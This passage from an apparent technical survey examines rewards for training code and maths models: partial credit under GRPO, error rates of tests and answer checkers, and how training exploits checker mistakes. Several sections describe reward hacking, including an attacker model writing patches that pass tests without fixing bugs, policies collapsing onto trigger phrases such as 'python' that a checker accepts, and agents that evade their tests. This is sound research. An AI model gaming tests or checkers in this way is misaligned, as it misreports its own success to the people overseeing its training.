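| Share of tests passed, $s$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| $-0.3+1.3s$ | 0.48 | 0.09 | 1 |
| $s^{0.5}$ | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1 |

Now suppose GRPO samples eight programs, of which one is correct, three return −1 and four are nearly right. The advantages are:

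| Scoring rule | Returns −1 | Nearly right | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, or four values | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| $s$, or $-0.3+1.3s$ | +0.43 | −0.85 | +2.13 |
| $s^{0.5}$ | +0.54 | −0.90 | +1.97 |

Training with pass-or-fail rewards makes both wrong programs less likely, but partial credit makes the constant program more likely, even though the group contains a correct solution. The two rules in the middle row give the same advantages because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any added constant or positive multiplier. Making the first few tests count more, as in the last row, only makes training favour the constant program more strongly.

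If the group instead has four programs that always return −1 and four that are nearly right, a pass-or-fail reward gives no update because none is correct. Any of the partial-credit rules gives the constant programs +1 and the nearly right ones −1, so the policy moves away from programs that are one edit from success. A correct program still earns the most, so a policy that often finds one will probably recover. A policy that seldom succeeds, which partial credit was meant to help, is at greater risk.

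A better test suite would reverse this. If nine of the ten lists contained a positive number, the nearly right program would pass nine tests and a constant program would pass few. Partial credit would then push training in a useful direction, while a pass-or-fail reward would give no signal. The usefulness of partial credit depends on whether programs that pass more tests are closer to correct.

### Test results as something to read

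Running a program produces error messages and details of each failed test, but all the rewards so far reduce these to a number. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lets the model read the messages and details. The model writes a program, and the software runs it on a set of public tests. If any test fails, the software adds the results to the conversation and the model tries again, up to three attempts in total. The final program must also pass a private set of tests.

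The reward is +1 if the final program passes every test and −1 if it fails any, with a penalty of −0.2 for each response that contains no valid code. Keeping some tests private matters because the model could otherwise copy the expected outputs from the feedback into its next program.

This set-up assigns credit to each attempt as a whole. A second model estimates the expected reward before each attempt, and every token in the attempt gets the same advantage, roughly the reward still to come minus that estimate. Suppose the estimate before the first attempt is −0.4, the first attempt fails, and the third succeeds. The first attempt then gets an advantage of about 1 − (−0.4) = +1.4, even though its program was wrong. This is reasonable if the failure produced an error message that led to the solution. But the first attempt gets the same credit if the third ignored the message and started afresh,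 in which case the first contributed nothing.

On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved 27.5% of the test problems before training and 40.1% after. When the model made three independent attempts without feedback, the gain was much smaller, from 26.2% to 30.3%. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with results from an unrelated problem, the trained models became much worse at repairing their errors. So the models had learned to use the content of the feedback, not only to write better or more varied drafts.

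### From matching patches back to pass or fail

Real software is harder to test automatically than competition problems, because someone first has to install each project and get its tests running. *SWE-RL* (2025) avoided this by scoring the model's code without running it. The training data came from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The model received a description of the problem and the relevant code, reasoned about them, and wrote its own change. The reward was based on how similar this was to the developers' change.

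Similarity takes little compute, but it can be badly wrong in individual cases. Suppose the developers' change to `largest` contains the line `if n > best:` and the model writes `if n < best:`. The two lines share 11 of 12 characters, yet the second makes the function search for smaller numbers. Replacing the whole function with `return max(numbers)` would be correct but look very different from the developers' change. Le and colleagues had rejected this kind of reward in 2022 because similarity to a reference correlates poorly with correctness. Even so, *SWE-RL* reports that its model gained general reasoning skills from reinforcement learning on software data alone. A reward that is wrong about many individual solutions can evidently still be useful on average, at least when the model starts far from the developers' solutions.

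In February 2025, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reported strong results from reinforcement learning on code. One OpenAI model had placed in the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, using hand-written strategies to choose which programs to submit. The later o3 model reached a gold-medal score on the same problems without those strategies. The paper gives little detail about how programs were scored during training, so it's poor evidence for any particular reward.

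By 2026, developers had automated much of the work of making real projects testable. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the method used by Alibaba's Qwen team. Software splits a pull request into the fix and the tests that came with it, restores the project to its state before the fix, and builds a script that runs the tests. The script must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. During training, the script's pass or fail result is the reward. The Qwen team uses this method because such results are widely considered the most reliable reward for these tasks, and because software can produce the tests in large numbers.

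Better models probably made this choice easier. At the 2% success rate of 2022, about 72% of GRPO groups of 16 attempts would have produced no gradient with a pass-or-fail reward, so researchers had good reason to look for differences between failed programs. One of Qwen's internal models passed the tests in about 60% of its attempts on the training tasks. If every task had that success rate, fewer than one group in a thousand would produce no gradient. Real tasks vary, and models still fail every attempt at some of them, but comparing attempts now provides much of the information that once had to come from partial credit. Researchers also don't have to decide how much credit a program should get for compiling or for passing a sixth test.

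Developers also want things from a program that a pass-or-fail result doesn't cover, such as a web page's appearance and interaction. For web pages, the Qwen team uses models that judge them against written criteria, including one that operates the finished page in a browser.

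## How often do tests and answer checkers give the wrong verdict?

The calculations so far mostly assume that the checker is right. Published error rates for checkers range from under 1% to more than half, and much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers count. For example, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong can be small even when a determined attacker could get a wrong solution accepted on most tasks.

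### How a test suite samples behaviour

Most functions accept far more inputs than anyone can try, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong on untested inputs. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of studies on automatic bug fixing, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore call a program "plausible" if it passes its tests and "correct" only if it meets the requirement across its whole range of inputs. They also point out that a test can run a faulty line without checking the value it produces.

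Gorinski and colleagues give an example with two functions for the nth Fibonacci number. One stops calling itself when n equals 0, and the other when n is 0 or less. The tests use 0, 8 and 12, and both functions pass. Given −1, the first keeps calling itself with smaller numbers until Python raises an error, while the second returns 0. The first function is wrong only if it should handle negative numbers, which the task doesn't specify. Because of cases like this, any estimate of how often tests are wrong depends partly on judgement.

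HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python tasks, has an average of 9.6 tests per task. Liu, Xia and colleagues (*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, 2023) raised the average to about 764. They used ChatGPT to generate unusual inputs, a program to make many more by altering those, and rewritten reference solutions to produce the expected outputs. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set.

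One of ChatGPT's programs was supposed to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. It sorted them and then put them into a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. Small numbers such as 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out of a set in order, so the program passed the original tests. It failed an added test with 6, 8 and 1.

The choice of tests matters more than their number. Liu and colleagues cut the suite to about 16 tests per task, mainly by keeping those that had caught other models' mistakes. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the smaller suite, close to its result on the full one. They also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One solution rejected 31 December as an invalid date because it was missing a pair of brackets.

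MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and its extended version has about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled 16 programs per task from a model with 1.5 billion weights. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extended ones. These failures were concentrated in about a third of the tasks. Larger suites can also give wrong verdicts, so some of the programs that failed may be correct.

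Zhang then reviewed all 2,821 programs from training runs that the original tests had accepted and the extended tests rejected. Only 47.6% were demonstrably wrong (uncertainty interval 36% to 61%). In most of the other cases, the extended tests rejected acceptable code, used inputs that the task didn't allow, required an arbitrary convention or hit a time limit. For two other small models, the share of demonstrably wrong programs was 45% and 63%. Counting all these programs as false positives would therefore roughly double the estimated error rate of the original tests.

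### Wrong patches in real projects

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model must write a patch (a change to the project's code), and the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the developers' tests and found that between 7.2% and 8.4% of the passing patches from three tools failed at least one. In one case, a new encoding function did not match the project's existing decoder.

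A much higher figure is often quoted. Gupta and Joshi, for instance, write that a patch known to be wrong passes on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. The number comes from the first version of Rajan (2026), *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, which used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack 49 tasks. The model was given the bug report, the tests and the start of the true fix, and proposed up to three patches per task that were meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. It succeeded on 14 tasks, or 28.6%.

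In the November 2026 revision, Rajan compared the passing patches with the true fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the attacker's only passing patches were the true fix or a trivial rewording of it, so the attacker's success rate fell to 22.4%. A newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 57.8% of the same tasks, or 32.0% when it couldn't see any of the true fix. The tests were the same throughout, so the success rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

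These rates measure what the tests would permit. To find how often ordinary attempts pass but are wrong, Rajan examined SWE-smith, a set of solutions that developers had used as training data because the solutions passed their tests. The sample contained 873 solutions whose text differed from the true fix.

| What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Tasks where Sonnet 5.5 found a passing patch that behaves differently from the true fix | 57.8% |
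| The same, counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes | 21.8% |
| Sampled SWE-smith solutions that behave differently from the true fix on any input | 60.7% |
| The same, counting only inputs that the bug report describes | 19.4% |
| Sampled SWE-smith solutions that a reviewing model judged to be wrong | 6.9% |

Most of the differences were harmless, such as a different order or format. One real error was a program that loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. The 6.9% figure comes entirely from models' judgements, and a second reviewing model classified more of the solutions as wrong. Similar reviews found 5.4% wrong in a second training set and 2.3% in a third. For honest attempts at real bugs, a few per cent is therefore a better estimate of the share of passing solutions that are wrong than 28.5%, although the rate varies by project and by model.

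### When tests and instructions disagree

Tests also reject correct work, especially in large projects where a bug can be fixed in several ways. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct had different code from the developers' patches, and some of them changed a different part of the program. A correct patch can fail if the developers' tests depend on a function name or an error message that isn't in the instruction.

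Wrong verdicts are common among the tasks that models find hardest. According to Rajan, an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. A second OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes the repair of that benchmark. An agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference patch, and a judging model read failed attempts to decide whether the model or the task was at fault. The developers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The number that had given wrong verdicts may be smaller, since the audit also looked for instructions that gave away part of the solution.

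Test quality differs a lot between benchmarks. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) had a model score the official tests for three benchmarks, partly on whether they avoid checking details specific to one implementation. With a pass mark of 80 out of 100, it kept 63% of the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, 93% of SWE-bench Multilingual and 97% of DeepSWE. Even after SWE-Bench Pro was repaired, Rajan's attacker found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

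Training data has the same problem on a larger scale. The test scripts that the Qwen team builds from pull requests must fail on the broken version of a project and pass on the repaired one, and an agent rewrites any script that doesn't. This check shows that a script can tell the two versions apart, but not that it tests what the instruction asks for, because the developers may have settled the details somewhere else.

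*The Verification Horizon* describes instructions that are only a few words long or refer to a private Slack discussion. It also describes tests that check behaviour unrelated to the instruction, or that expect the output to contain a typo from the original code. In one of the training sets Rajan examined, two tasks had tests that covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the bug report could pass.

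To filter out such tasks, the Qwen team built a quality judge, an agent that can open the project, run commands and read the tests. It checks whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. The team runs the judge several times per task and takes a majority vote. They compared the results with human labels. In the table, precision is the share of the judge's positive answers that are also positive in the human labels. Recall is the share of the human positives that the judge also marks as positive.

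| Judge, with three votes | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 97.3% / 92.2% | 74.0% / 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| Qwen-Max with examples and the true fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

The judge is good at recognizing clear instructions, but people found that about a quarter of the tasks it labels as having matching tests don't have them. Matching tests are harder to recognize because the judge has to work out from the source code which behaviour the tests exercise. Showing it the true fix mostly helps it find more of the good tasks. Filtering with the judge therefore improves the pool of tasks but leaves many mismatches in it.

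The Qwen team had one of its models try each task several times and found a much larger share of low-quality tasks among those it never solved than among those it solved often. This is expected, because even a capable model can hardly guess a function name that only the tests mention. It also complicates the methods described earlier that make extra attempts at prompts with rare successes. Some of those prompts are broken rather than hard, and the success rate alone doesn't show which.

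### Tests written by models

When developers' tests are thin, a model can write more. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to catch the wrong patches found in the audit. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the correct fix, which is the source of the claim that 61.9% of repair tests written by language models are defective. The faults were ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong import path, an argument passed twice, or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation.

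Running each new test on the true fix removes tests that wrongly reject it, but some of the remaining tests catch nothing. In the runs that used this filter, a judging model labeled certain tests as able to block a wrong patch. Rajan could check 42 of these labels by running the code, and 16 were false because the wrong patch also passed the test. A later version of the procedure ran each test on both the true fix and the wrong patch, and produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in SWE-smith.

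A test that accepts the true fix can still reject a different correct one. According to Rajan, *SWEPatchTest* found that only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones. The benchmark excludes tasks that existing test-writing systems handled easily, so this figure applies to difficult cases.

### How an answer checker compares two answers

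Checking a mathematics answer looks simpler, since there is only one result to compare. A rule-based checker extracts the answer, usually from a box, and normalizes it, for example by removing spaces and formatting commands. It then tests whether the normalized answer is equivalent to the reference.

If a checker's last step only compares characters, it rejects 1/2 when the reference answer is 0.5. A developer can write a rule for that pair, but the next model may write "one half" or 50%. Converting both answers to numbers handles more cases, but the checker then needs a tolerance for rounding, since 0.3333 isn't exactly 1/3. Symbolic algebra software can recognize that two formulas are equal if it can parse them. Whether 2/4 should count depends on whether the problem asked for lowest terms. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition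 problems, by up to 10 points.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested the checkers directly, without using a model's solutions. Xin took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. A checker that rejects such a rewrite has made a false negative, and no human needs to confirm it. The audit covered four configurations, two of which use the same library, Math-Verify:

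| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer descended from DeepSeekMath's | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation, fractions against decimals |
| String, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | No verdict on the other 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation |

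Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX configuration. For example, it accepted one half but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The string normalizer rejected about a quarter of the answers rewritten from fractions to decimals or vice versa.

The ranking in the table needs some care because the four rates don't cover the same rewrites. Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it is meant to handle. The string normalizer rejected every rewrite of a set and every unreduced fraction, but those rejections don't count against its 95.2%. The rewrites are also artificial. Real answers contain far fewer stray full stops, so the 53.8% doesn't mean a model loses almost half of its correct answers.

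Rates on real answers come from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They collected 8,000 solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o to label each final answer as right or wrong. Human annotators agreed closely with these labels on a sample. On solutions by a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, three common checkers had a precision of about 99% or higher, so nearly everything they accepted was right. Their recall, meaning the share of right answers they accepted, was lower:

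| Checker | Average of four mathematics sets | Hardest of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 93% | 88% | 47% |

The checker rejected 45° where the reference answer was π/4, although the question asked for an angle. It also rejected an answer that wrote out the formula for the number of ways to choose four items from n, where the reference used the standard symbol. Recall was lower for stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to their solving problems with more complicated answers. The checker therefore tends to reject a larger share of correct answers as the model improves.

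In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models re-examine 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The two models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual review of 200 of those confirmed 199. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. It is therefore compatible with Huang's result, even though it looks much higher. Suppose a model gives 800 right answers and 128 wrong ones, and the checker rejects every wrong answer and 10% of the right ones. Then 80 of its 208 rejections are mistaken, which is also 38.5%. The most common causes of mistaken rejections in Xu's data were ordinary words in an answer, formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval against an inequality.

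### Judging models as answer checkers

A language model can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without a specific rule, so developers also use models to compare answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. The judging model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

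How much harm a false-positive rate of 33.6% does depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. If the judge's two error rates stay the same at every level of difficulty, 1,000 answers would give:

| Right answers | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 754 | 34 | 4% |
| 500 | 419 | 168 | 29% |
| 100 | 84 | 302 | 78% |

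This judge looks precise on easy problems, but most of the answers it accepts on hard ones are wrong. A rule-based checker that never accepts a wrong answer doesn't have this problem, however hard the task. A judge's precision is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how often the model being judged is right.

Huang and colleagues' results show the same effect. One untrained judge with 7 billion weights had a precision of at least 97% on each of the four mathematics datasets. On the answers that Math-Verify hadn't accepted, its precision averaged 79% and its recall 59%. About a sixth of those answers were right, judging by how a random guesser scored on them.

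Training a judge for the task helps considerably. A specialized judge with 1.5 billion weights reached 90% precision and 86% recall on the same rejected answers. Huang and colleagues also combined the two kinds of checker, using the judge only on answers that Math-Verify rejected. With this judge, recall on the hardest dataset rose from 88% to 98%, while precision stayed at about 98%. These scores come from a fixed set of answers, and a policy in training can find inputs that the set doesn't contain. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

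### Which way each checker errs

An answer-matching rule accepts only answers it can show to be equal to the reference, so it rejects an answer in an unfamiliar form even if it is correct. A test suite rejects a program only when a test fails, so it misses any mistake that the tests don't reach. Judging models don't default to either verdict, but they may accept too many answers because a plausible wrong answer resembles a right one. Gupta and Joshi report that answers on which judges disagreed were mostly wrong.

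All of this has exceptions, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to accept wrong solutions or reject right ones depends on what it tests and who built it. Tests written by a model often reject the true fix, and developers' tests that demand unstated details reject other correct patches. One judging model they cite, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, though the wrong answers in that test were artificial.

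Answer-matching rules can also accept wrong answers. The three-stage checker in Xin's audit treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01% of the reference answer. For a reference of 10,000, that allows an error of 1, so the checker accepts 10,001. It accepted every off-by-one answer that it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none below that. AIME answers never exceed 999, so someone who tested the checker only on that competition would not have found this fault.

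## What does training do with a checker's mistakes?

Error rates like those in the previous section are measured on a fixed set of solutions. During training the solutions change, because the policy shifts towards those the checker accepts. Two checkers with the same error rate can therefore affect training very differently, depending on whether the policy can learn to produce wrong solutions that the checker accepts.

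### A simple model of checker errors

Let $a$ be the checker's false-positive rate, as a share of wrong solutions, and $b$ its false-negative rate, as a share of right ones. On average a right solution earns $1-b$ and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference between them is

$$J=1-a-b$$

With $a=0.10$ and $b=0.20$, right solutions earn 0.80 on average and wrong ones earn 0.10, so $J$ is the difference, 0.70. If half the attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.45. Right attempts then have an average advantage of +0.35 and wrong ones −0.35, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A perfect checker would give +0.5 and −0.5, so the learning signal here is 70% as strong as it would be with a perfect checker.

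A checker's mistakes shrink the gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation makes this reduction larger on hard prompts. If only 10% of attempts are correct, the gap falls from 3.33 with a perfect checker to about 1.86, which is 56% of its original size.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how fast GRPO changes the chance $p$ of a wrong solution, in the simplest case with one right and one wrong way to answer:

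$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. When $J$ is above zero, the share of wrong solutions falls to zero. When $J$ is zero, the checker accepts right and wrong solutions equally often, and training has no systematic effect. When $J$ is below zero, the checker accepts wrong solutions more often than right ones, and accuracy falls to zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as $J$ is positive, errors change the speed of learning but not the final result. At $J=0.5$, training should need about twice as many steps as with a perfect checker.

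This conclusion assumes that errors depend only on whether a solution is right, so every wrong solution has the same chance of being accepted. A checker that rejects answers followed by a full stop, or a test suite that contains no negative numbers, breaks this assumption. The conclusion also requires enough training time and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, the final accuracy also depends on $J$.

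### Experiments with random errors

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the test verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
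| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of $J$ mattered as predicted. Training stopped after two passes over the data, so we don't know whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. When the policy is 12.8% accurate, about 83% of the programs that the checker with false positives accepts are wrong, much as with the judging model on hard problems in the previous section. A checker whose only mistake is rejecting correct programs accepts fewer of them, but every program it accepts is correct. Rad and colleagues' formula predicts that training progresses faster without false negatives once the policy is nearly always right, but this policy never came close to that accuracy.

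In a better-known experiment, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025, *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards of every attempt on 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Training failed when they reversed the rewards on 50% of the questions, where the rewards carry no information.

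Another of their experiments suggests a different explanation for this apparent tolerance. They rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases, such as "we know that", and never checked its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.2% before the model began to reason for so long that it ran out of space to answer. Most of the rise from 5% therefore didn't require knowing which answers were right. Lv and colleagues conclude that training mainly draws out reasoning that the model learned earlier. If so, the 72.0% is weak evidence that a model can learn a new skill from such unreliable verdicts.

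Other models and set-ups did much worse. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero, although $J$ was still 0.4. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but they did not use clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

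The damage also depends on whether errors affect whole groups or single attempts. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual attempts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. One likely reason is that individual errors can give different rewards to attempts that deserve the same one. If all eight attempts in a group are wrong, reversing the whole group still gives them equal rewards and no update. With independent errors on 10% of attempts, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight is scored differently from the rest, and the policy then learns from a meaningless comparison.

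Errors in the reference answers are less random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references grew, with no safe level. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong references were the model's own mistakes, and accuracy on five benchmarks fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of references were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. When a reference is one of the model's typical mistakes, the checker accepts that mistake and rejects every right answer, so $J$ is negative on that question even if it is positive overall.

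### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with predictable ones. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program always knows the right answer, and added one fault at a time to the checker. The table gives accuracy on new problems after training:

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
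|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

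Qwen lost 3.4 points when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and 85 points when it accepted every response containing the word "python". Rewarding that word led the model to write Python-like code, which it could not run, followed by an invented result. The other trigger word, "Certainly", had a different effect because a response can open with it and continue with ordinary arithmetic.

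Egashira and colleagues measure this with the trigger's conditional advantage. They take the attempts that contain the trigger, compute their advantages from correct verdicts, and average them. A negative value means attempts with the trigger are worse than average. In runs with 51 three-word triggers, triggers that were common at the start and had a negative value tended to cause a collapse, while those with a positive value tended to stop progress early. Rare triggers with a negative value usually disappeared as the model learned to answer correctly.

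The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial attempts. Rewarding it led the model to repeat the prompt endlessly, and accuracy ended at 2%. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of the initial attempts, and accuracy reached 89%. A fault in the checker also does harm only if the policy produces the trigger during training. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same fault did it no harm.

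Predictable false negatives were much less damaging because a policy can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. OLMo instead added repeated words that confused the language detector.

### Why a rare error can do more harm than a frequent one

Suppose a policy works out a problem in 99% of its attempts and gets 60% of those right. In the other 1% it writes a trigger phrase, which is never right but always accepted. The checker makes no other mistakes, so it accepts only 2.5% of wrong attempts and has an excellent-looking $J$ of 0.975. But the average reward is 0.6 for working out the problem and 1 for writing the trigger phrase, so training favours the trigger phrase.

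If each round of training multiplies the odds of using the trigger by 1.5, and the honest attempts don't improve, the result is:

| Round | Attempts with the trigger | Average reward | True accuracy | Wrong attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 59% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 10% | 64% | 54% | 22% |
| 12 | 57% | 83% | 26% | 77% |
| 18 | 94% | 97% | 4% | 97% |

The reward rises throughout training while accuracy collapses. $J$ never falls below zero, because the checker never rejects a right answer. The simple model fails here because it treats all wrong solutions alike, including the one kind that earns more reward than a genuine attempt at the problem.

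A checker that accepts a random half of wrong solutions has a $J$ of only 0.5, but it doesn't create this incentive. Working the problem out earns 0.8 on average, while writing nonsense earns 0.5. Similarly, a trigger that works only half the time earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 from honest work. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. When it earned a reward 80% of the time, training was slow but didn't collapse completely.

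In a real model all solutions share the same weights, so rewarding right solutions can also make accepted errors more likely. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the share of accepted solutions that are wrong grows when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

Here $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the directions in which to move the weights to make right solutions, accepted errors and rejected solutions more likely, respectively. The current share of accepted solutions that are wrong is $q$. The product on the left is positive if moving the weights away from rejected solutions and towards right ones also favours accepted errors over right solutions. The other term is never negative and grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so accepted errors can lead to more accepted errors. A strongly negative product can still make $q$ fall.

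Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, and the model had already seen examples of copying the hint. After GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right.

Collapses also happen with judging models that weren't designed to fail. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to accept responses that opened like reasoning. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers, and settled there within about 170 steps. The judge didn't have to accept empty answers often at the start for this to happen, because a policy that found the error could then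 give an empty answer every time.

Not every real loophole has this effect. In Zhang's runs on the weak MBPP tests, the policy received 8.4 points of extra reward from the tests, according to Gupta and Joshi. But its accuracy on other problems hardly changed, and the amount of wrongly accepted code didn't grow over 800 steps. The way a wrong program passes those tests usually depends on the task, so there was probably no single habit to learn. Coding agents that can edit or evade their tests have more options, which a later section covers.

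### Why did random rewards improve Qwen?

In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward doesn't depend on the answer, so it has a $J$ of zero and shouldn't teach a model anything. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

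One possible explanation is that clipping strengthens the model's existing habits. Suppose an update can raise a token's probability by at most 20% of its current value. A token at 60% can rise to 72%, but one at 1% can only reach 1.2%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes this proposed effect as upper-clipping bias. Even if the rewards cancel out on average, the limit could favour what the model already does. Qwen2.5-Math often writes out its reasoning as code, and that habit may help it on these problems.

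*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) provides evidence against this. It rewarded answers for their format and length, without checking whether they were correct, and still found significant gains with clipping switched off. But such a reward isn't random, since it can teach a model to finish its answer in the expected form, so the result doesn't show what clipping does when the reward is random.

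Another explanation is contamination: the benchmark's problems may have been in the model's training text. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Training with random rewards might then make the model more likely to recall answers it had memorized. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with newly generated calculations. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable results, and reversed rewards caused a rapid collapse.

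The third explanation is the strength of the model. Gupta and Joshi report that *Exploration vs Exploitation* found that the clipping bias was too small to guide learning and that random rewards improved some models outside the Qwen family. Contamination of Qwen doesn't explain those gains. Contamination fits the rest of the evidence well, especially the lack of steady gains on new problems, but it doesn't explain how an uninformative reward brings out memorized answers. Clipping could be the mechanism, so the contamination and clipping explanations may be partly compatible.

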